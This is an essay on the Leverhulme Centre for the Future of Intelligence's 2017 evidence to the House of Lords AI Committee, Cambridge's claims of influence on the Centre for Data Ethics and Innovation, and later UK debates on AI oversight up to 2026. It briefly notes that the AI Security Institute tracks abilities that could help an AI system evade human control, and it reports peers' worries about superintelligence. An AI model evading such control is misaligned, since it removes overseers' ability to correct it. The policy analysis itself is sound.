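# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's written evidence to the House of Lords AI Committee (2017)

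## The 2017 Lords inquiry and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), part of the University of Cambridge, study the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 CFI sent written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee). The House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, had asked the Committee's thirteen members to examine what advances in AI would mean for the country. Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, wrote most of the submission. The Committee published its conclusions on 16 April 2018 in *AI in the UK* (the 2018 report).

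CFI's paper was one of 223 that the Committee received. Much of its later reputation comes from *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study that the University of Cambridge entered for the 2021 national assessment of research. The case study lists the submission among the steps by which CFI influenced the creation of a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a Lords inquiry works, what happens to the papers it receives, and who had already proposed what before the summer of 2017.

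### What a Lords select committee can do

The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, revises bills and questions ministers. It does much of its investigative work through select committees. Some continue from year to year, while others are "ad hoc". Under the House's rulebook, the *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, an ad hoc committee has one task and ceases to exist on completing it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was ad hoc and, according to its page on Parliament's website, ended when it published its report. Its members therefore could not continue as a committee to press the government about the evidence they had read.

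In early 2017, 45 members of the House of Lords proposed subjects for new committees. The Liaison Committee, which advises the House on its committee work, chose AI from these proposals, along with citizenship and political polling. Its chairman, Lord McFall of Alcluith, said in a debate on 3 April that the committee had looked for subjects that would use members' expertise, complement the work of House of Commons committees, cut across government departments and fit into one parliamentary session (Hansard, 2017).

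A Lords committee has a formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", but it rarely needs to use it because witnesses normally come voluntarily. The rules reserve a summons for people who have refused repeated invitations and whose evidence is vital. The Lords can invite members of the Commons, where most ministers sit, and people outside the United Kingdom, but cannot compel either group to attend.

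A committee also cannot change the law, spend public money or give the government orders. It produces a report, based on the chairman's draft and agreed by a majority of its members. The government has undertaken to answer in writing, within two months if possible, and the House normally debates the report after that. Ministers can reject every recommendation, or adopt one without crediting the committee. Lord Higgins, who had sat on an earlier ad hoc committee on personal service companies, complained of this in the April debate. He said that the Treasury minister concerned had kept officials from giving evidence, and that the government had then put many of the committee's ideas into a Budget with "absolutely no acknowledgement".

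His story shows why it is hard to measure a submission's influence. Omission from a government document is weak evidence that nobody in government was listening. But an idea that becomes policy may have had many advocates, and its adoption doesn't show which of them mattered.

Other members disagreed about how much attention Lords reports receive. Lord Naseby thought the reports were good but little noticed, both in the country and in government departments. Lord McFall pointed to newspaper editorials on recent Lords reports, particularly those about the European Union. Lord Campbell-Savours remarked that an ad hoc Lords committee could spend six or twelve months on an inquiry, whereas two months was considered lengthy in the Commons.

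### The Committee's task and its call for evidence

The House appointed the Committee on 29 June 2017 to examine the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI and to make recommendations (Hansard, 2017). Lord Clement-Jones chaired it. The other twelve members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. The Committee had until 31 March 2018 to report.

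The Committee issued its *Call for evidence* (2017) on 19 July and gave respondents seven weeks, until 6 September, to reply. The Committee asked eleven questions under seven headings.

| Heading | What the Committee asked |
|---|---|
| The pace of technological change | 1. Where AI stands, how it will probably develop over 5, 10 and 20 years, and what will speed or slow it. 2. Whether the current excitement is warranted. |
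| Impact on society | 3. How best to prepare the public for wider use of AI. 4. Who gains most and least, and how to reduce the disparities. |
| Public perception | 5. Whether to improve public understanding of AI and engagement with it, and how. |
| Industry | 6. Which sectors stand to benefit and which do not. 7. What to do about the data monopolies of large corporations, and how to manage data for the public good. |
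| Ethics | 8. What the ethical implications are, and how to resolve the negative ones. 9. When a lack of transparency in AI systems ("black boxing") is acceptable and when it is not. |
| The role of the Government | 10. What part the government should take, and whether and how to regulate AI. |
| Learning from others | 11. What other countries and international organisations can teach the UK. |

Most of these eleven questions are about the near future and things a government could act on. Question 1 covers only the next twenty years. None of the questions mentions machines more capable than people, or the possibility of losing control of them, and the word "safety" occurs once, in a note to question 8, between consent and diversity. Respondents could raise longer-term concerns, but had to decide where they fit.

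The Committee wanted "pragmatic solutions", with practical examples, and asked each respondent to explain how they had defined AI. Respondents did not have to answer every question. The Committee set a maximum of six sides of A4, but in the instructions at the back of the same document it only "strongly preferred" six pages and asked for a one-page summary with anything longer.

Every submission became the property of the Committee, which could publish it at any stage, but it became evidence only if the Committee accepted it. Once told of acceptance, authors could publish the text themselves if they indicated that they had prepared it for the Committee, but they were then legally responsible for its content. Publication by Parliament carries more protection. Parliamentary privilege, the set of legal immunities that Parliament needs for its work, covers witnesses as well as members. According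 to the House of Lords rulebook, it includes absolute protection for all papers that the House orders to be printed.

Accepting a submission put it on the public record and allowed the Committee to quote it, but did not imply that the Committee agreed with it or that any particular member had read it closely. Members may not have read every submission closely, given the volume of evidence. The Committee received 223 written submissions, which would come to about 1,300 pages if each ran to the maximum length. It also heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017 and made several visits, including one to CFI in Cambridge. It had a staff of three and two specialist advisers.

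### What AI could do in 2017

Respondents to the inquiry were writing about AI that was much more limited than today's. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. This was the best-known achievement in AI at the time, but AlphaGo could only play Go. Voice recognition on phones and spam filters in email already used machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Software could translate between languages, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), judged that it struggled with syntax and did not grasp the meaning of what it translated.

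The Committee's 2018 report opens with an imagined day full of AI that was already in use or, in the Committee's view, soon would be. An app chooses when to wake its user, a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment, a hospital gets an X-ray result at once, and a faked video shows a member of Parliament. Software for reading X-rays was only beginning to enter limited use at the time. The Committee adopted the government's definition of AI as technologies able to do tasks "that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or images. It added that such systems can usually learn or adapt.

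Two terms from the 2018 report matter for reading CFI's evidence. Narrow AI performs a limited range of specific tasks, sometimes better than people. Artificial general intelligence would have the full range of human intellectual abilities and might surpass them. The Committee, citing evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general intelligence, and it used "AI" to mean narrow AI unless it specified otherwise. Few people would have found that odd in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

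### CFI and its purpose

CFI was barely a year old when the call for evidence went out. The University of Cambridge had announced the centre in December 2015, in *The future of intelligence*, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". The centre opened in 2016 with partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Cambridge's more recent description, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partners. Huw Price, a philosopher, became academic director, and Cave joined as executive director in July 2016.

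The plan for CFI came partly from another Cambridge institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as pandemics, war and dangerous technologies. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes CFI as a stand-alone centre that would collaborate closely with CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, helped develop the proposal. He said in the university's announcement that CFI would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and set it in a wider context, alongside subjects such as the different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons.

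That gave CFI an interest in both the short and the long term from the start. Its mission statement, which Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) reproduces, is to build a community of researchers with strong links to technologists and policymakers, so that people "make the best of the opportunities of artificial intelligence" in both the short and the long term. CFI has studied the transparency of algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy, as well as how machines with human-level intelligence would affect the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in print that researchers and policymakers should not treat short-term and long-term concerns separately. The Lords' questions were almost entirely about short-term concerns.

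### Price's proposal and the Commons report of 2016

People connected with CFI had already given evidence to Parliament once before the Lords inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. Price sent it a paper in April, in a personal capacity, while CFI was still getting started.

Price's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* dealt only with the long term. He began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 Good tried to put an economic value on an "ultra-intelligent machine". He thought it might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the enormous effect could be good or bad. Price thought this still held. Every step towards such a machine would be commercially valuable, so companies and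 governments would keep making progress by default. Nobody could say when artificial general intelligence would arrive, though most researchers in one survey thought it more likely than not within the century.

He argued that because the moment of danger or opportunity could not be predicted, a single decisive government intervention made little sense, and the country needed continuous monitoring instead. He recommended a standing body of technologists, academics and policymakers, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, to monitor the long-term future of AI and advise on it. He wanted its focus to be explicitly long-term from the beginning, because otherwise short-term concerns would always displace long-term ones.

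The Commons committee reported on 12 October 2016, after receiving 67 written submissions and hearing 12 witnesses. It thought it was too soon for sector-wide regulation, but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. In paragraph 73 it recommended "a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence" at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and applying AI and advise the government on any regulation needed. Its members would come from computer science, law, philosophy, social science, industry and the public.

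The University of Cambridge case study says the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body" and cites paragraph 65 of the report, but that paragraph does not mention Price. There the committee credited two other proposals. In joint evidence, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute had proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, after Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission", and its chief executive had complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The report does cite Price's evidence in a footnote near the start, to support the statement that general AI does not yet exist.

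The recommendation also differs from what Price had asked for. Both he and the committee proposed a permanent advisory body, but Price wanted his to be close to the Chief Scientific Adviser and focused on the long term. The committee placed its commission in a research institute and asked it to examine "recent and potential developments", mainly to work on principles and possible regulation. The commission's permanence does not show that the idea came from Price, because Nesta had modelled its proposal on the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which was also a standing body.

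Price had an indirect connection with paragraph 65. He was a co-founder of CSER, one of the four organisations behind the joint evidence, and he had coordinated his own paper with a response by CSER's Simon Beard. So it is fair to count him among several people who urged the committee to recommend a permanent body, which it did. The university says the committee took up his suggestion, but the paragraph it cites does not go that far. The university's account also leaves unclear whether the suggestion was Price's or CFI's, when Price had written only for himself.

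The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission on 21 October 2016, and the government's response to the report followed on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's list of publications for the *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. No such commission existed when the Lords began their own inquiry that summer. CFI could argue for one in its own name when answering the Lords' Question 10, on the role of the government.

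## What CFI's submission argued

According to CSER, Stephen Cave was the submission's main author, with additional input from staff and collaborators of CFI and its sister centre. The Committee filed it as AIC0182. On 11 October 2017, AI Business reported in *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* that the first batch of written evidence was public. A House of Lords notice, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, gave the number received by then as 207 and listed CFI among the organisations whose papers the Committee had accepted.

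The full text of the submission could not be opened, so this account relies on the Committee's 2018 report and the University of Cambridge's case study. Together they show that CFI warned about bias in algorithms and argued for a new body to govern AI. The submission's exact date, its definition of AI, the questions it answered and any requests it made about research funding or long-term effects are unconfirmed.

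### Bias in data and in algorithms

CFI wrote that finding and correcting biases was technically hard because the problem was partly what algorithms did with the data. Algorithms "might exacerbate certain biases, or hide them, or even create them". The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence quoted CFI on this point in a discussion of prejudice in AI systems.

The Committee's example of bias was software for screening job applications. The software is trained on a company's records of past applicants and learns which characteristics the successful ones shared. If interviewers used to turn people away because of their age or ethnicity, the software can learn to do the same. CFI argued that correcting the records or collecting better ones may not be enough to prevent this.

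Some simple examples, which are not CFI's own, show why. Suppose a company hired 60% of past applicants from one group and 40% from another, and group membership is the only information the software has about each applicant. If it predicts the most likely outcome for each applicant, it will accept everyone in the first group and reject everyone in the second. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the data to 100 in the software's decisions.

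A developer can hide a bias just as easily, for example by removing ethnicity from the records but leaving in postcodes, which can be closely associated with it. The software could still disadvantage the same people, but anyone who checked its list of inputs would find no mention of ethnicity.

An algorithm can also create a bias when every record is accurate and nobody was treated unfairly in the past. If 95% of applicants belong to one group, software designed to make as few mistakes as possible overall may use a rule that works well for that group and badly for the other 5%, because the smaller group has little effect on the total number of errors.

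CFI's argument is therefore a reason not to rely only on more representative data, the most immediate solution that witnesses offered the Committee. Someone also has to examine a finished system's decisions and compare its mistakes across groups. In her oral evidence, Sandra Wachter, a specialist in data protection law, similarly suggested that systems too opaque to understand could be audited during or after data processing, with the audits backed by some form of certification. The Committee agreed that developers should consider bias in algorithms as well as in data.

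After quoting CFI, the Committee gave the example of Google, whose image-recognition software had failed to distinguish black people from gorillas. Nearly three years after the problem came to light, Google had not fixed the software and had only disabled searches for gorillas in products such as Google Photos. The case is good evidence that such faults are hard to correct, even for a company with Google's resources, but weaker evidence for CFI's more specific claim, because the Committee did not say whether the fault lay in the training photographs or in how the software processed them.

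Other organisations made this argument too. Research Councils UK, then the umbrella body for public research funders, told the Committee that discrimination might appear only once an algorithm processed particular data. The legal information company LexisNexis UK also looked beyond the training data, and traced biases to the data that a system processes in use and to the person or organisation that created it. At least in the quoted sentence, CFI added a distinction between making a bias worse, concealing it and producing a new one. The distinction is useful because each calls for a different check. For example, comparing a system's decisions with its training data can reveal a bias that has grown, but finding a hidden one requires knowing which groups the applicants belong to, and the developer may have deleted that information.

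The Committee also reported that academics from CFI wanted a wider range of disciplines involved in dealing with bias. It did not cite the written submission for this, and its members had visited CFI in Cambridge, so the academics may have made the point in conversation. The reason the Committee recorded came from Wachter, who said that philosophers, social scientists, legal theorists and political scientists had long studied prejudice, and that leaving them out would mean missing important issues.

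That reason supports the request reasonably well. In the hiring example, a programmer can measure how often the software wrongly rejects people from each group, but deciding which differences are unfair is a moral and legal question. CFI did have an interest in the request, because it was an interdisciplinary centre with philosophers in senior posts, and bringing more disciplines into AI research would favour institutions like it. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want support from people outside such centres.

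### The proposed body for governing AI

The University of Cambridge says that CFI's team "made the case for a new AI governance body" in the written evidence. That argument would have been a natural answer to the Committee's tenth question, on the government's role, and it fits with Huw Price's 2016 proposal to the Commons.

The university's source for the statement is pages 173 and 174 of the Committee's 2018 report, which it describes as "written evidence", but those pages are in an appendix about the Committee's visit to Cambridge. Someone may have confused two documents, and the university was well placed to know what its own researchers had written. But readers can't use the reference to check whether the proposal was in the submission or how CFI worded it.

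The university's description also leaves out what the body would do. "Governance" could cover several quite different institutions:

| Possible kind of body | What it could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Follow developments in AI and warn ministers | Technical staff and access to researchers |
| Adviser | Recommend principles, policies or new laws | A remit from the government and ministers willing to listen |
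| Regulator | Set binding rules, investigate companies and penalise them | Legal powers, normally granted by Parliament |

Price's 2016 proposal was mainly for a monitor that would also give advice, while the Commons committee's commission would have been an adviser. The university uses much the same name for these two, CFI's 2017 proposal and the government's later CDEI, which may make the four look more alike than they were. The similar names are not enough to conclude that CFI was asking again for Price's long-term monitor, or that it described something like the CDEI in advance.

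It is equally uncertain what gap CFI wanted the new body to fill. Its warning about bias could have been part of the case for one. If unfairness can arise inside an algorithm, a person refused a job or a loan has little chance of detecting it, and a company may have no commercial reason to look. This supports outside scrutiny but not necessarily a new institution, because the government could instead give more staff and technical expertise to an existing regulator, such as the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. To justify a new body, CFI would have needed a further argument, perhaps that AI raised problems that no existing regulator had the remit or skills to handle.

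### Simon Beard's separate evidence

The Committee received a second paper from the same circle of Cambridge researchers, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017). Beard had help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, Martina Kunz of CFI and Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire, and organised the paper around three of the Committee's eleven questions.

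Beard first addressed who was gaining most and least from AI. He argued that the Committee should treat both the size of the benefits and their distribution as primary concerns when assessing AI's potential. This standard is demanding, because a policy that made the country richer on average could still fail it if nearly all of the gains went to a few people.

Beard's second subject was the catastrophic risk that future advances in AI could pose. The Committee had not asked about catastrophe, so he raised it in answer to the question on ethical implications and how to resolve the negative ones. In the third part of his paper, he discussed how governments might reduce the risks, but also how their intervention could make the problem worse.

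Both papers addressed fairness, but they described different problems. Beard asked who gains from AI across society, while the passage quoted from CFI is about whether a particular system treats people properly. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A lender could use even-handed software and keep all of the savings for its shareholders. A government could tax AI companies and share the proceeds widely while employers kept using software that rejected good applicants from minorities.

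The submissions differ most clearly in their emphasis on catastrophic risk, which was the subject of one of the three parts of Beard's submission. CFI's known arguments are about bias and governance, both of which apply to the narrow AI of 2017. CFI may also have discussed the longer term, which was part of its mission. The two centres may have agreed to divide the subjects between them, since Price and Beard had coordinated their papers for the Commons inquiry a year earlier, but CSER's description of the two submissions does not mention an agreement.

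CFI wanted a new institution, and Beard warned that government intervention could backfire. How far the two papers agreed depends on the powers CFI wanted this institution to have. An advisory body would be compatible with Beard's warning, because advisers who studied AI before ministers legislated could make a badly designed law less likely. A regulator would fit less well, because it could impose harmful rules itself if it acted too early or misunderstood the technology.

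The Committee had two submissions from Cambridge, CFI's and Beard's, which came from overlapping groups of people who already worked together. CSER staff contributed to CFI's paper, Kunz of CFI contributed to Beard's, and Ó hÉigeartaigh held posts at both centres. Any agreement between the two should therefore count for less than agreement between independent submissions.

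## What became of the proposals, 2018 to 2026

In its Industrial Strategy of November 2017, less than three months after the deadline for written evidence, the government promised to set up CDEI, a new body to advise on "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data, including AI". The Committee was still hearing witnesses and did not report until April 2018. If CFI helped to bring CDEI about, it did not do so by persuading the Committee to recommend it.

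### What kind of body CDEI was

Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that CDEI would "not be a regulatory body". He wanted it to have ethicists as well as technical experts. The tasks he listed included writing an ethical framework, recommending policy changes, promoting standards for the use of data and developing "data trusts", arrangements that let organisations share data safely. He also said he did not want to give a new body too much to do.

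Ministers had therefore chosen an adviser, though they may have wanted a stronger body later. When they advertised for a chair in January 2018, they said they intended to put CDEI on "a statutory footing in due course". An Act of Parliament could have given CDEI legal powers and would have made it harder for a later minister to abolish. The Committee warned the government against accidentally creating something close to a regulator, but thought the plans for CDEI could be a blueprint for a regulator if the country ever needed one.

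The Committee did not recommend another body. Its members agreed with one witness, Nicola Perrin, who had complained that people were proposing "a proliferation of different bodies".

### Testing Cambridge's claim

The University of Cambridge describes CFI in its 2021 case study as "partly responsible for the inclusion of AI governance" in CDEI's remit. On a web page for the general public, the university makes the stronger claim that CFI's research "led to" the inclusion. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since the university acknowledges in the case study that CFI was "one of many organisations lobbying for this new form of governance".

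Its best evidence is a testimonial from Cora Govett, a deputy director in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was designing CDEI. She wrote that Stephen Cave gave her team "critical help" in its early work to establish the need for a new body, and that he "heavily shaped" CDEI's first programme of work. He and his colleagues took part in several roundtables and contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting", the use of data about people to decide what to show them online.

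Govett was in a position to know, and she named particular pieces of work. Later events also fit her account. By November 2018 CDEI was starting its first two studies, on bias and microtargeting. Many organisations had raised bias with the government and Parliament, so the bias study is weak evidence of CFI's influence, but the microtargeting study matches a paper to which Govett says CFI contributed.

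Govett's testimonial warrants some caution. Universities collect such testimonials for an assessment that affects their public funding, and an official who writes one has no reason to list everyone else who helped. Govett described meetings and conversations but did not mention the evidence that CFI sent to the Lords. The case study's reference for that evidence leads instead to the Committee's note of its visit to Cambridge.

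The idea of a new body was also older than CFI's submission. The Commons committee had recommended its AI commission in 2016. The Conservative Party's manifesto for the June 2017 election had promised a commission on data use and ethics, and the Royal Society, the national academy of science, had recommended a body to oversee how the country governs data. Both proposals were public before the Committee asked for evidence in July. Once the Conservatives were back in government, some kind of data ethics body was likely whatever CFI wrote.

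This doesn't quite refute the university's claim, which is about AI entering the remit. The manifesto and the Royal Society focused mainly on data, so somebody had to add AI, and CFI's researchers were talking to the officials who drafted the remit. But those officials had other reasons to include AI. In the same Industrial Strategy, the government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges", and a data ethics body that didn't cover AI would have looked odd. CFI probably had more effect on what CDEI did first than on whether its remit covered AI.

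### The government's response and the debate of 2018

The UK government answered the Committee on 28 June 2018 in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*. It agreed that "blanket" regulation of AI would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It said the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would have £9 million and would give ministers "independent, expert advice". The Committee had also made nine recommendations about CDEI. The government answered them only in part or not at all, explaining that it would first consult the public on what CDEI should do.

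The government's answer on bias was less complete. The Committee, like CFI, had warned about bias in algorithms as well as in data, and had asked for a publicly funded competition to develop tools for auditing training data. The government acknowledged that datasets may reflect the inequalities of the society they come from, and promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute and to recruit a more diverse AI workforce. It did not commit to the competition or address whether an algorithm could introduce bias of its own.

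The Lords debated the Committee's report on 19 November 2018. Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). He welcomed the appointment of a chair for CDEI and the consultation on its role, but asked whether CDEI would have the resources it needed and would ever produce a national ethical framework. He also reminded the House that the Committee had not suggested a new regulator.

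CFI came up once, when the Bishop of Oxford quoted Cave's remarks at the report's launch. Cave had objected to the technology industry's motto, "move fast and break things", because some things, such as democracy and equality, "are too important to be broken". The bishop said that conscious machines and artificial general intelligence had kept him awake at night when he joined the inquiry, but he now thought those risks were "probably more than a generation away" and worried about political advertising and jobs instead.

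### The follow-up of 2020 and the end of CDEI

Because the Committee no longer existed, the Lords Liaison Committee checked on progress. Its December 2020 report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, called for better coordination of AI policy, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*. It also called for CDEI to publish national standards for developing and using AI ethically, according to the news article *Government can’t be complacent with AI, says Lords report*. Writing standards would have given CDEI more authority than advising ministers. Clement-Jones argued for a cabinet committee to approve a five-year AI strategy. The government replied on 22 February 2021 with *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021).

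CDEI did not grow into that role. Ministers announced changes to its work and advisory board on 10 September 2021 (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice added to its published list of members (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). The news site The Record reported that the government had not publicly announced the closure. In October 2023 Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible, said in an answer that the members' fixed terms had ended and that CDEI would draw on expertise from across its parent department (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023).

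The loss of the board mattered more than the change of name that followed. In 2018 the government had promised independent advice, and outside experts on a board can disagree with ministers more easily than civil servants can. Without the board, CDEI was a team inside a department. On 6 February 2024 the UK government (2024) renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, to highlight its work on tools for organisations that want to use AI responsibly. A minister later confirmed that its formal remit had stayed the same (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

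The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced on 22 January that the Government Digital Service and the AI Opportunities Unit, another team in the department, would absorb its work. Ministers could make these changes without asking Parliament because CDEI had never received its statutory footing. Civil servants still work on algorithmic transparency and the responsible use of data, but the advisory body that CFI helped officials to design no longer exists.

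### The AI Security Institute

In November 2023, two months after CDEI's board closed, the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute to address a different set of concerns. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute should have been helping people use AI instead.

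The institute's researchers test AI models for dangerous capabilities. By January 2026 they had tested more than 30, and one of their priorities was to track abilities that could help an AI system evade human control. In 2016 Huw Price had proposed to the Commons a permanent body to monitor AI's long-term future, and the institute is much closer to that than CDEI ever was. However, no document connects the institute to his paper or to CFI's submission, and by 2023 concern about advanced AI had many other sources.

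Price had expected short-term concerns to push out long-term ones, but in 2023 something like the reverse happened. According to The Record, critics complained that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was concentrating on existential risk and neglecting how the state already used AI, for example to predict welfare fraud. CDEI's board had been responsible for those practical questions. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that policymakers should consider near-term and long-term problems together, but the government ended up handling them in separate places, without an independent board for either.

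The institute also has little power and relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies for access to their models. In January 2026, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench (non-party) peer, suggested that the government consult on giving the institute a basis in law and requiring companies to let it test their models.

### The Warnock approach and the debates of 2026

The Committee's 2018 recommendations on reducing the risks of AI dealt with legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but did not mention general AI. In January 2026 members of the Lords discussed superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, on at least three days. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first of these debates, on 8 January, by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026).

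On 26 January 2026, Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked the government to set up an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock had led into human fertilisation and embryology (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She worried that the AI Security Institute was only working out what AI does, "rather than what it should do". The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied by describing the institute's research and did not say whether she would consider an inquiry.

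Warnock began work in 1982, when in vitro fertilisation was new. Her committee had to decide what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos, and proposed that they stop experiments after 14 days. At the time nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than two days, so the limit ruled out no research that was then possible. Parliament passed a law in 1990, after the inquiry had settled the moral question. The law created a regulator to apply it, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which came into being in August 1991.

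Three days after Harding's question, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and cited Warnock as an example to follow. Clement-Jones replied that his Committee had recommended this approach eight years earlier, "but sadly it has not been followed" (Hansard, 2026).

Clement-Jones's recollection was slightly generous. The Committee's 2018 report did describe Warnock's work, in a box that drew on Harding's written evidence, but only to explain Hancock's comparison between CDEI and the embryology regulator. The Committee's recommendations on institutions and regulation do not include a Warnock-style inquiry. CSER and its partners had proposed one to the Commons in 2016, so researchers close to CFI had supported the idea, but the Lords took it from Harding. Clement-Jones may have meant the broader principle of settling the ethics early, which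 the Committee did support when it asked CDEI to draw up a code of conduct for AI.

He was right that the government had not followed Warnock's order of events. It announced an advisory body first, expected that body to work out the ethics, and put off the legislation. It is less clear that Warnock's order would suit AI. His model took nine years from the start of the inquiry to the opening of the regulator, so a similar process beginning in 2018 would have ended in 2027. Embryo research also takes place in laboratories that a national regulator can license. Camrose, by then in opposition, pointed out on 26 January that people can develop AI almost anywhere, so regulation of superintelligence would have to be global. Hunt's answer to this kind of objection was that Warnock's rules had helped to set an international standard, and that Britain could do the same again.

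It is also hard to decide where to draw the line, because AI has no measure as simple as a count of 14 days. Tarassenko described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from the ability of an unskilled person to performance beyond all humans, and urged ministers to consult on rules before general AI reached the second level. He placed general AI at the first level, but progress during 2026 has made that judgement out of date. Such a rule depends on somebody testing the models, which may be why he wanted stronger powers for the institute as well as the commission that Harding had proposed. He suggested that the Alan Turing Institute could run the commission, which is almost exactly what the Commons committee had recommended in 2016.

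Clement-Jones is the clearest example of how outlooks have changed since 2018. In the earlier debate he had said that the Committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", who was known for dire warnings about AI. In 2026 he told the House that nobody had a method for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years. He said he had joined an international call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agreed on how to do it safely.

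One debate cannot show what the whole House thought. The speakers had chosen to take part, and Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee both thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. The speakers disagreed about the remedy. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium "the only safe way forward", Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one, and Lord Markham feared that a pause by Western countries alone would let North Korea get ahead. But nobody in the debate deferred the problem for a generation, as the Bishop of Oxford had in 2018.

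### UK legislation in late 2026

Successive governments have kept to the Committee's 2018 position that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to add binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 it agreed with a Commons committee that the country needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

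A year later Clement-Jones complained that he had seen neither the consultation nor a draft bill. Lloyd would not speculate about future legislation. On 3 February 2026 another minister, Lord Leong, said that the government would legislate "where necessary" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a former member of the Committee, was still asking for a bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026).

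On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He said in a statement from his office that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, six years after Clement-Jones argued for one. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill, but the magazine *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.
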